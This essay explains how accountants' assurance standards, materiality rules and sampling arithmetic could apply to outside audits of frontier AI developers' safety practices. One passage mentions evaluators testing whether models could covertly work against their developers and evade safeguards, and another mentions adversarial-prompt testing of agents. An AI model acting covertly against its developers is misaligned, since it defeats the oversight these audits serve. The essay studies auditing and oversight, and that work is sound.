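# Graded assurance levels for external audits of frontier AI companies

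## What an audit of an AI company's safety practices is

In an audit of an AI company's safety practices, an independent outsider gathers evidence on a claim, judges the claim against stated benchmarks and reports a conclusion for other people to rely on. Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement, and the most familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The practice is new in AI, where it concerns frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, and counts as developers both firms that train such models from scratch and firms that significantly extend an existing one.

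Many frontier AI companies have published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in their models, but few people can see whether the companies follow them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists even senior managers, board members and employees on unrelated projects among those who may not know. Outside checks remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly because the rules are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists.

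Accountants have a general standard for assurance on things other than accounts, ISAE 3000 (Revised), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the standard still applies to everything except historical financial information and sustainability reporting, so it covers AI safety practices. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that AI auditors should adopt it instead of reinventing the profession. Brown is not neutral, since his firm has campaigned for the standard, but it is hard to dispute his narrower point that the standard supplies a structure for audits and none of the AI-specific benchmarks.

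### The parts of an assurance engagement

Suppose a developer publicly claims at the end of the year that it followed its release procedure for every model it deployed that year. The procedure has four steps. Testers measure a new model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards switched off. Staff compare the results with the danger thresholds in the company's safety policy. Engineers add whatever safeguards the policy prescribes. Finally, a named executive signs the release before users get access.

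The table lists the parts of an audit of that claim. Its definitions are simplified from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | The party answerable for the thing under examination | The developer |
| Auditor | The independent party that gathers evidence and reports | An outside firm with no stake in the releases |
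| Intended users | The people the auditor expects to use the report | Business customers, insurers, regulators, the board |
| Subject matter | The thing in the world that the auditor examines | What staff did before each release this year |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | The written release procedure |
| Evidence | The information behind the auditor's conclusion | Test logs, signed release forms, server records, interviews |
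| Conclusion | The auditor's written finding | A statement on whether the claim holds |

The company's claim is separate from its subject matter, the releases. The claim is information that the company produced by comparing those releases with its procedure. Any difference between the claim and a correct comparison is a misstatement, which under ISAE 3000 can be an honest mistake, a deliberate falsehood or an omission. If the company left one model off its list of deployments, the claim could be false even if every release on the list followed the procedure.

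In the example, the company has determined which releases complied and the auditor checks the result, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor would use the raw records to determine for itself which releases complied.

The intended users of an audit can all be inside the company, so an audit can be genuine even if nobody outside reads it. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the British accountancy body, requires at least one user other than the responsible party, but allows that user to be in the same organisation, as when a board wants assurance about operations that management runs.

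Most difficulties in an audit come from its criteria. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. Brown gives "the system is fair" as a claim that no auditor can test, whereas an auditor can test whether a hiring system's selection rates across groups stay within a defined tolerance. "Our models are safe" is untestable for the same reason. The release claim is easier to test, but only if the procedure defines its terms. For example, it must specify whether a lightly retrained version of last month's model counts as a new "model", and whether a model is "deployed" when only the company's own engineers use it. Otherwise, two competent auditors could examine identical records and reach opposite conclusions.

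One remedy is to rewrite the company's policy as a list of specific controls and check each in turn. Homewood and colleagues compare this with using the policy's text as it stands and with recasting it as processes and scoring how mature each one is. All three approaches start from a policy the company wrote, so the neutrality of the criteria remains in question. Recognised bodies have issued few criteria for AI, and an auditor who uses custom criteria has to do more to show that they are suitable.

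Auditors assess both the quantity of evidence, which they call sufficiency, and its quality, which they call appropriateness. Forty signed release forms show that an executive signed them, but they are poor evidence that the tests came before the signatures. Automatic timestamps from the testing system would be better evidence of that. The wording of the conclusion depends on the depth of the work. Accountants give a positive opinion for reasonable assurance, the higher level, but for limited assurance they report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material problem.

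### Safety frameworks and safety cases

The release procedure is based on the developer's safety framework, a published account of the AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds or conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

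A threshold usually describes what a model could help somebody do. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model that reaches this level must have strong safeguards before release. Comparing test results with thresholds, as staff do in the example, therefore requires judgement even when everyone acts in good faith. An auditor can establish far more easily that staff made the comparison than that they made it correctly. This is also a legal matter in California, where state law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

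A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering. A safety case supports one decision, whereas a framework sets rules in advance for all of a company's models. A developer about to release a model might argue that its filters stop novices from getting help with a pathogen, and cite the results of attempts to defeat the filters, the rate at which monitoring catches misuse, and a plan for withdrawing access. Each of these rests on assumptions, such as that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. An auditor of the release claim might only confirm that the safety case exists, as with any other document the procedure calls for, or might judge whether the argument is sound, which is much more work.

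### Verification, evaluation, compliance and adequacy

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for determining whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, a question that in principle has a yes-or-no answer. Examples include checking the release claim or a figure for how much computing power went into training a model.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or describes a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluator might spend weeks testing how well a model writes working attack code, even if the company has made no claim to check. The evaluator reports what they found, and somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

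In a compliance check, auditors determine whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

In an adequacy judgement, the auditor decides whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks. This requires a standard from outside the company, and there is little agreement on what that standard should be.

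A company can comply with its safety framework even if the framework is inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve providers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management standards. The median score was 18%, and a provider that adopted every competitor's best practice would still have scored only 54%. Some providers also appeared to have weakened their commitments over time without explanation. A company that writes its own criteria can loosen them and still truthfully report full compliance. The scores do not prove that the frameworks fail, since the criteria come from other fields and, according to the study, managing AI risk well may take methods that nobody has developed yet. But they do show that compliance alone is little evidence that a framework is adequate.

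### Materiality

Every set of records contains errors, so auditors report on whether a claim is free of *material* error. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence decisions that the intended users make based on the information.

Errors in a company's accounts are all measured in money, so a financial auditor can add them up, compare the total with the company's profit, and set in advance the amount above which an investor would care. The auditor can also set a lower threshold to work to, because many small errors may add up to a large one.

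There is no common unit for measuring how serious a deviation from a safety procedure is. Suppose the developer deployed forty models during the year and skipped the dangerous-capability test for one of them. The error rate is 2.5% whichever model it was. If the untested model was a smaller, cheaper variant of one that had already passed, hardly any customer would change a decision over the lapse. If it was the company's most capable model, and the first to come near the threshold for help with biological weapons, the lapse is the audit's most important finding for the year. Any lapse makes the claim false if "every" is read literally, but the auditor still needs a way to judge how serious the falsehood is.

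ISAE 3000 describes a close parallel, in which an organisation complied with nine provisions of a law and broke the tenth. The standard gives no formula for this case, so the auditor has to weigh how significant the broken provision is and how it relates to the others. Other factors the standard lists apply fairly directly to AI: whether the deviation was intentional, whether a result fell on the wrong side of a threshold, how serious the consequences of non-compliance are, and how many people the subject matter affects. The number of people affected matters a good deal for AI, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm will never read an audit report or base a decision on one. Without this factor, a test based on readers' decisions would give them little weight.

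Developers could make the auditor's task easier by stating how much risk they accept, but few do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, in contrast with aviation and nuclear power, AI safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, providers scored below 25% on defining verifiable risk tolerances. Claims about how a model behaves are also difficult to audit because its answers vary from run to run. Brown considers it unsettled how that variation affects materiality and how many answers make a sufficient sample.

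Under ISAE 3000, the threshold at which an error counts as material is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what the report's users need to know. An auditor giving limited assurance looks for errors of the same size but does less work, and is therefore more likely to miss them.

### Why "audited" says too little

Two auditors can both report truthfully on the example company and tell its customers very different things, partly because their audits differ in scope. The company's claim covers every model, but an auditor with limited time tends to look at the flagship product. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. They note that a developer also has research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for single customers, any of which may be riskier than the system in the report. In their example, a fairly thorough audit might conclude that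 the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is useful but covers only one deployment.

An audit's conclusions also depend on how much access the auditor has. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model can learn a lot about its behaviour, but needs internal records and interviews to learn the order in which staff ran tests and signed forms. Under the accounting rules, if the client's restrictions would, in the auditor's view, leave it unable to reach any conclusion, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law compels it to accept. This rule binds an AI evaluation group only if the group chooses to work under the standard.

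An audit's length affects both how much the auditor can see and how long the findings stay true. A three-week audit examines the system only as it is during those weeks, and the company may change a filter, connect a new tool or alter the model's standing instructions the week after. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems that are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

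Audits differ in how far the auditor was prepared to doubt the company, and readers are least likely to notice this difference. ISAE 3000 requires professional scepticism but lets the auditor accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to think otherwise. That is sensible when the concern is carelessness, but it gives much less protection against a developer that backdates a test log. An auditor who set out to catch backdating would need other sources of evidence from the start.

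The word "audit" can cover very different kinds of work, as OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors show. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists four organisations with different jobs. Apollo Research is to test whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire is to study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. This is independent scrutiny with unusually deep access, but as described, it would not establish whether OpenAI followed its release procedure for every model it deployed.

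Readers could learn from a graded report which kind of scrutiny the company had received. Accountants' two levels of assurance serve this purpose in part, and Brundage and colleagues intend their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to do the same, with the highest meant to withstand deliberate deception. The value of a grade depends on what the auditor can truthfully claim at that level.

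## Reasonable and limited assurance in accounting

Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much work the auditor does and how the auditor words the conclusion. Besides ISAE 3000, two other sets of standards are relevant. American accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which have the prefix AT-C. ISSA 5000, the newest of the three, covers companies' sustainability reports.

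### Definitions and wording

Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much audit risk the auditor accepts. Audit risk ("engagement risk" in the IAASB's ISAE 3000) is the risk that the auditor gives a clean conclusion although the claim is materially wrong. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor giving reasonable assurance reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. An auditor giving limited assurance accepts a higher risk, but must still plan to obtain a "meaningful" level of assurance, one likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". ISAE 3000 sets no numerical threshold for either level and leaves the acceptable risk to professional judgement.

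An auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive judgement about the claim, while one giving limited assurance uses a negative form, "nothing has come to our attention", which can be true simply because the auditor hardly looked. Partly for this reason, an auditor giving limited assurance must summarise the work in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

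American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination (AT-C 205) and a limited assurance engagement a review (AT-C 210). In an examination, the accountant gives a written opinion on either whether the subject matter meets the criteria or whether the company's own statement about it is fair, according to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. In a review, the accountant customarily writes that they are not aware of any material changes the claim needs. A review gives less assurance than an examination, though its name may sound thorough to outsiders.

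The AICPA is revising both standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) describes drafts from February and March 2026. GAO, the US congressional watchdog that also sets government auditing standards, supported the AICPA's effort to take account of ISSA 5000. The AICPA had issued no final version by 22 August, according to *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), a briefing by the compliance vendor Bright Defense.

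ISSA 5000 has the same two levels. In August 2025 the IAASB published separate extracts of the material for each level, and acts.co.za's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025) puts each extract at about 193 pages. So although an auditor does less work for limited assurance, there are about as many pages of rules and guidance to follow. Accounting Academy's *IAASB extracts from ISSA 5000 for limited and reasonable assurance engagements* explains that the IAASB wanted to help regulators and standard setters find the material relevant to their decisions.

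### The work behind each level

Auditors can use the same techniques at both levels. They ask staff questions (inquiry), read records (inspection), watch people work (observation) and repeat a calculation or procedure themselves (reperformance). They also obtain evidence directly from outsiders (confirmation) and compare figures with what they would expect (analytical procedures). The levels differ in which techniques auditors emphasise and how many items they examine.

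An auditor giving limited assurance identifies the areas where a material error is likely and focuses on them. They may rely mostly on inquiry and analytical procedures, doing little or no testing of controls and gathering little or no evidence from outside the company. They can also select fewer items and use quarterly totals where an auditor giving reasonable assurance might use monthly data.

An auditor giving reasonable assurance must assess the risks of material error and design procedures in response. This includes understanding the company's relevant controls, which are the steps that prevent or catch errors, such as software that keeps a model closed to users until an executive has signed off. The auditor must evaluate the design of these controls and check that the company has put them in place, and asking the staff in charge of them is not enough for either task. The auditor must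 also test whether the controls worked in practice if the audit plan relies on them, or if other procedures alone could not supply enough evidence. The second condition could easily arise at an AI company, where most of the evidence about a release may be in the company's own computer systems and only as reliable as the controls over those systems.

Suppose a developer's deployment list shows twelve models for the third quarter, but its testing team has only eleven reports. An auditor giving limited assurance may ask the team about the gap and accept an answer that fits what the auditor already knows, for example that one model was a renamed copy of another. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would normally ask for records that confirm the explanation.

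Under limited assurance, an auditor who comes to believe that the claim may be materially wrong must do more work until they can conclude that it probably is not, or determine that it is. This duty begins only once the auditor notices a warning sign. If the team filed an extra report in the first quarter, the yearly totals would match at forty models and forty reports, and an auditor who looked only at those totals would have no reason to ask about the third quarter.

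### How far each level stretches

Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance ranges from just above the point where the work adds more than inconsequentially to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. At the bottom of the range, an auditor might interview a few managers and compare some totals. At the top, an auditor might inspect most of the records and test several controls, since ISAE 3000 permits auditors to use procedures that it requires only for reasonable assurance. Both auditors would give the same negatively worded conclusion, so a reader can tell the two audits apart only by the summary of work.

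An auditor decides where in the range to aim by considering the subject matter, common practice for similar engagements and what users need to know. The more serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion for users, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful. ISAE 3000 acknowledges that the consequences may be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. This is a strong argument against limited assurance on, say, whether a developer tested its most capable model for help with biological weapons. But the factors also include users' expectation of a quick and cheap conclusion, which favors less assurance, and the standard does not rank them.

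Reasonable assurance also has a ceiling. Auditors can very rarely reduce audit risk to zero, or justify the cost of trying, and ISAE 3000 gives several reasons that apply directly to the release claim:

- The auditor tests a sample, so an untested model may be the one that skipped a step.
- An administrator may be able to override the software that blocks unsigned releases.
- A signed form is persuasive evidence that an executive approved a release, but it does not prove that they read the test results.
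- The auditor relies on judgement both to choose the evidence and to interpret it.

According to Thomson Reuters' *Audit and attest report changes*, auditors of American company accounts must state in their reports that reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and does not guarantee that an audit will detect a material error.

### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the factual findings. The accountant gives no conclusion and therefore no assurance. The American standard for this work is AT-C 215. O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* lists agreed-upon procedures as a separate service alongside examinations and reviews.

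For the release claim, a finding might read: "We compared the time of the executive's signature with the time of first user access for all forty models. For thirty-nine, the signature came first." This evidence is precise, and on this one point it may be stronger than anything an auditor collected for limited assurance. But the reader has to decide whether one late signature matters and whether anything else should have been checked. In an assurance engagement, the auditor is responsible for choosing the procedures and may need to add more if something unexpected turns up.

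When a developer hires an outside team to run a fixed set of tests on a model and report the scores, the team is doing something close to this, even if the developer calls it an audit. The team may be skilled and honest, but nobody has taken responsibility for deciding whether the tests were enough to support a wider claim.

### Two sign-offs for the release claim

An auditor who obtained reasonable assurance on the developer's claim could write:

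> We have examined the company's claim that it followed its written release procedure for every model it deployed this year. We planned and carried out our work to obtain reasonable assurance. In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects.

An auditor who obtained limited assurance could write:

> We carried out a limited assurance engagement on the company's claim that it followed its written release procedure for every model it deployed this year. We did different and less extensive work than reasonable assurance requires, so our assurance is substantially lower. Based on that work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong.

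A full report would also identify the criteria, the responsibilities of each party, the professional and ethical rules the auditor follows, and the work done. ISAE 3000 sets no sample sizes, so the table shows one plausible plan of work for each level.

| Part of the claim | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The list of models is complete | Ask product managers which models went live and compare the list with public announcements | Rebuild the list from server and billing records, then look for models missing from the company's version |
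| Testers measured dangerous capabilities with safeguards off | Interview the head of testing and read some test reports | Inspect the settings and raw results for a sample of models, and rerun some tests |
| Staff compared the results with the thresholds | Read the comparison for the most capable models | Repeat the comparison from the raw results for a sample, and investigate any disagreement |
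| Engineers added the safeguards the policy prescribes | Ask engineers what they added and read their summaries | Inspect the version that users received and test whether its safeguards were active |
| An executive signed before users got access | Look at several signed forms | Match signatures to access logs, test the software that blocks unsigned releases, and obtain timestamps from an outside hosting company |

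At both levels, the auditor must ask the company for a management representation, a formal written statement that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor must then compare the statement with the other evidence and consider whether the people who signed it were in a position to know.

An auditor can also give separate conclusions, at different assurance levels, on different parts of a claim. For example, the auditor could give reasonable assurance that executives signed before release and limited assurance on the comparison with thresholds. Readers would learn more from this than from a single limited-assurance conclusion on the whole claim.

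Lowering the assurance level does not solve the problem of vague criteria, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. If the policy sets its threshold at "significant help" to an attacker and nobody can say what counts as significant, the auditor cannot solve the problem by doing less work and wording the conclusion negatively. The auditor can leave out the comparison with that threshold and report on the rest, but may need to tell readers that the report does not cover the whole procedure.

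### Conclusions that are not clean

Accountants call a clean conclusion "unmodified." An auditor modifies the conclusion if the claim is materially wrong or if the auditor could not get enough evidence. The form of the modification depends on whether the problem is confined to part of the claim or is so material and pervasive that it undermines the whole claim.

| Problem | Confined to part of the claim | Undermines the whole claim |
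|---|---|---|
| The claim is materially wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The auditor lacks evidence that could matter | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a specific problem. If the developer skipped the dangerous-capability test for one important model in May, the auditor might write that, except for that release, the claim is fairly stated. If the developer skipped the test for half its models, the auditor would give an adverse conclusion, meaning that the claim is not fairly stated. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no conclusion, for example because the developer lost most of its test logs.

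An auditor can add a paragraph that draws attention to something the company has disclosed, such as a mid-year change to the release procedure, and still give a clean (unmodified) conclusion.

If the company's own statement accurately admits a material failure, the auditor must normally give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the releases themselves. But if the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion about the company's statement, the auditor can give a clean one and add a paragraph that points to the admission. A reader who saw only the clean conclusion would miss the failure.

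### Scope limitations

A scope limitation occurs when the auditor cannot obtain enough good evidence, whether because the company withheld it or because nobody kept it. If the limitation appears after the auditor has accepted the engagement, the auditor can qualify the conclusion, disclaim it, or withdraw where the law allows.

Suppose the developer hires an auditor to give reasonable assurance, then refuses access to the raw test results for its most capable model. The auditor cannot assume that these results resemble the others. If the rest of the evidence is sound, a qualified conclusion that names the model might be enough. If the developer withheld raw results for every model, the auditor would have to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw from the engagement.

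The developer might then suggest switching to limited assurance, which needs less evidence. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may not agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification, and avoiding an unwelcome conclusion would be hard to defend as one. If the terms do change, the auditor may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. The developer also cannot use a scope limitation to hide an error that the auditor already knows about, because the auditor's report must describe both the error and the missing evidence.

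If a company refuses to sign the management representation, the auditor must discuss the refusal with the company, reassess the integrity of the people involved, and consider how far to trust everything else they have said or provided. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived American standard on companies' internal controls, was stricter about a related document, the company's written assertion. If the company refused to provide one, the auditor was to withdraw. If the law required the examination, the auditor was instead to disclaim an opinion, unless the evidence justified an adverse one.

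An auditor who withdraws avoids signing an unsupported conclusion, but the withdrawal may give outsiders very little information. When an audit is voluntary, the company might publish no report, and its customers may never learn that an audit had started.

### SOC 2 and certificates for AI agents

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls over its information systems against AICPA criteria. In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to these criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

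SOC 2 gives reasonable assurance because it is an examination. Its criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to include the others. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

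For a frontier developer, one such control might require a manager's approval before an engineer can open the files that contain a trained model. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant would sample engineers with access and look for the approvals. The control matters somewhat for safety, because a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards. But the accountant would not assess whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen, or whether the company's thresholds are sensible. "Reasonable assurance" describes how thoroughly the accountant checked the claim, so a company can have reasonable assurance on its access controls and none on its models' behaviour.

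In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that includes tests of AI systems. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Desai (2026), whose firm, Schellman, sells these audits, describes the offering in *Schellman CEO* as a SOC 2 examination paired with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and with tests that AIUC repeats every quarter.

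Accountants and AIUC divide the work for an AIUC-1 certificate. According to a press release from Schellman (2026), the firm's auditors collect evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, describes auditors reviewing an agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs meant to make it misbehave). These tests cover behaviour, which SOC 2 does not, and they are repeated quarterly, which may catch changes that an annual report would miss.

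Even so, the combined package does not provide reasonable assurance that an AI system is safe. Desai describes the examination and the certificate as separate, with only the examination carrying a recognised level of assurance. The certificate shows that an agent met AIUC's requirements, which include a "safety" category. The company and its assessors must also decide which agents to include. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, which is sensible but leaves the others uncovered for a time.

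The certificates also concern products built on AI models. KPMG, which obtained one for its own agent, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. A certificate for a customer-service agent gives buyers some evidence about that agent, but little about whether the developer of the underlying model tested that model for dangerous capabilities before release or acted on the results.

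AIUC's several roles raise a question of independence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps applicants find and fix gaps during the assessment, which usually takes four to eight weeks. It then tests and certifies them, and it also accredits the auditors. The accountants' ethical code treats a similar situation, in which a firm evaluates its own earlier work, as a "self-review" threat that needs safeguards. Desai writes more generally that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. AIUC's insurance business may give it a reason to test strictly, because an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails, but that incentive does not replace separating the firm that advises from the firm that certifies.

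The release claim would need its own engagement. An American accountant could examine it under AT-C 205, using the written release procedure as the criteria. MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, describes another option under AT-C 206, the American version of a direct engagement. Either engagement would give reasonable assurance, but only on whether the company followed its procedure.

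## The audit risk model and what it can put a number on

Accountants have a formula that splits audit risk into three parts, two of which depend on the company and one on the auditor. For some claims, an auditor can use it to work out how many records to inspect for a chosen level of assurance.

### Three risks and one product

The definitions of the three parts come from audits of company accounts, but they carry over to other claims with little change. In IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, part of the international rules for such audits, they are roughly as follows:

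- Inherent risk is the chance that a claim is materially wrong before anyone considers the company's controls. It is higher for a complex calculation than for a simple one.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls neither prevent such an error nor catch and correct it in time.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss an error that is there.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, gives almost identical definitions in *AS 1101* (2010).

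An auditor gives a clean report on a materially wrong claim only if three things happen in turn. An error arises, the company's controls let it through, and the auditor's tests miss it. The chance of all three is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the other two:

> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

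Both standards call audit risk a "function" of detection risk and the risk of material misstatement, which combines inherent and control risk, but neither contains this multiplication. IFAC adds only that some auditors find a mathematical version useful for planning. The multiplication appears in an appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, which also splits detection risk into the chance that broad comparisons of figures miss the error and the chance that a detailed test of individual items misses it. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, a guide from a state accounting society, confirms that under the newer American standard SAS 145 the risk of material misstatement is still the product of inherent and control risk.

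An auditor can assess the first two risks but cannot change them, because they belong to the company. So the auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, assesses the company's two risks, and solves for the last term:

> detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. If the auditor sets both inherent risk and control risk at 100%, detection risk must be 5%. If the company's controls would catch a material error about half the time, control risk is 50% and, with inherent risk still at 100%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 10%. A table in the PCAOB appendix includes both results. In some rows, the controls and the broad comparisons together bring the risk below 5%, so the auditor may not need a detailed test.

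This arithmetic could tempt an auditor to rate the client's controls generously, but having to test any controls the audit relies on limits this temptation.

Like ISAE 3000, the standards for auditing company accounts set no percentage for acceptable audit risk. The familiar 5% comes from a worked example in an older American sampling standard. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, remarked that the figure had apparently become a standard, though it was probably meant as an illustration.

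### How many records to inspect

Suppose a developer uses a filter to flag conversations about dangerous pathogens. The developer claims that a human reviewer reads every flagged conversation within a day and logs a decision. At the end of the year, the log holds 200,000 decisions.

The auditor draws entries at random and compares each with the conversation and the system's timestamps. A late review, or a decision with no sign that anyone read the conversation, counts as an error. The auditor must also decide what error rate would make the claim materially wrong. This is the tolerable error rate, *p*.

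If the true error rate is exactly *p*, one randomly chosen entry is correct with probability 1 − *p*. The log is so large that the draws are practically independent, so the chance that all *n* entries in the sample are correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If the true rate is higher than *p*, a clean sample is even less likely. An auditor who plans to accept the claim only if the sample contains no errors therefore needs:

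> (1 − p)^n ≤ detection risk, which gives n ≥ ln(detection risk) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table gives the smallest sample that meets this condition in four cases. The 20% for limited assurance is only an illustration.

| Case | Tolerable error rate | Detection risk | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance, no reliance on controls | 5% | 5% | 59 |
| Reasonable assurance, controls trusted to catch half of material errors | 5% | 10% | 45 |
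| Limited assurance, no reliance on controls | 5% | 20% | 32 |
| Reasonable assurance, stricter tolerance | 1% | 5% | 299 |

In a similar example in PCAOB guidance, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true error rate above 5% is acceptably low. With two or more errors, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high. Even one error weakens the evidence considerably, because if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one error about 19% of the time. To allow for one error, an auditor would have to plan for 93 items.

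Relying on controls reduces the sample by 14 records in this example, but the auditor has to test the controls first, which may be more work than reading the extra 14. The size of the log hardly affects the sample needed, so 59 records would work just as well for a log of two million checks.

The sample size depends much more on the tolerable error rate than on the level of assurance. Moving from reasonable to limited assurance removes 27 records from the sample, while lowering the tolerable rate from 5% to 1% adds 240. In a log of 200,000 checks, a 5% error rate means 10,000 conversations that nobody reviewed properly. That may be acceptable for invoices, but not if any one of the conversations could have helped somebody make a pathogen. If two missed conversations would be material, the auditor would need to inspect about 155,000 entries to keep detection risk at 5%. An audit report that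 gives only "reasonable assurance" omits the tolerable rate, which is more informative than the assurance level.

An auditor who samples the log also cannot find flagged conversations that are missing from it. PCAOB guidance describes the same limit for accounts, where sampling recorded items does not reveal omitted ones. To test for omissions, the auditor would have to start from the filter's output and check that each flagged conversation appears in the log.

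### Criticisms of the formula

Researchers have criticised the formula since at least the early 1980s. The criticisms concern how auditors estimate the three risks and whether the product of those risks is the right quantity to calculate.

The estimates can be wrong because the risks depend on one another. In Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler imagine two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. The same controls let more errors through at the riskier firm, so its control risk should be higher. A single cause, such as aggressive management, can also raise both risks. At an AI company, a review board that catches most mistakes when there are four releases a year will probably miss more of them if there are forty.

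The multiplication is still valid if the auditor estimates control risk for the cases in which an error has arisen. If the auditor looks at the controls in isolation, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the auditor is aiming for an audit risk of 5%, inherent risk is 50%, and the controls look as though they would miss 40% of errors. The auditor can then accept a detection risk of 25% and needs 28 records at a tolerable rate of 5%. But if the controls would miss 80% of the errors that arise at this company, detection risk must be 12.5%, and the auditor needs 41 records. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports the same general concern, that ignoring dependence can bias the estimate of audit risk.

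Dusenbury and his colleagues also supply one of the better defences of the formula, because auditors in their case studies did take earlier risk assessments into account when making later ones, as the formula requires. Leslie suggests making this easier by including controls that prevent errors, such as software that blocks unsigned releases, in the estimate of how likely an error is in the first place. Only controls that find errors afterwards, such as a weekly review of the release log, would count separately. This reduces the danger of giving the company credit twice for the same control.

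The objection to the product itself is harder to answer. The product is a joint probability, the chance that the claim is wrong and the auditor also misses the error, calculated before the audit starts. Somebody holding a clean report wants a conditional probability, the chance that the claim is wrong given that the auditor found nothing. Leslie starts from the fact that an auditor who finds no material error can be in only one of two situations. Either there was an error and everyone missed it, or there was never an error. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives what Leslie calls the posterior risk:

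> risk after a clean result = (IR × CR × DR) ÷ (IR × CR × DR + 1 − IR)

IR, CR and DR stand for inherent, control and detection risk. In the worked examples, Leslie keeps control risk at 30% and detection risk at 10%, and changes only the inherent risk.

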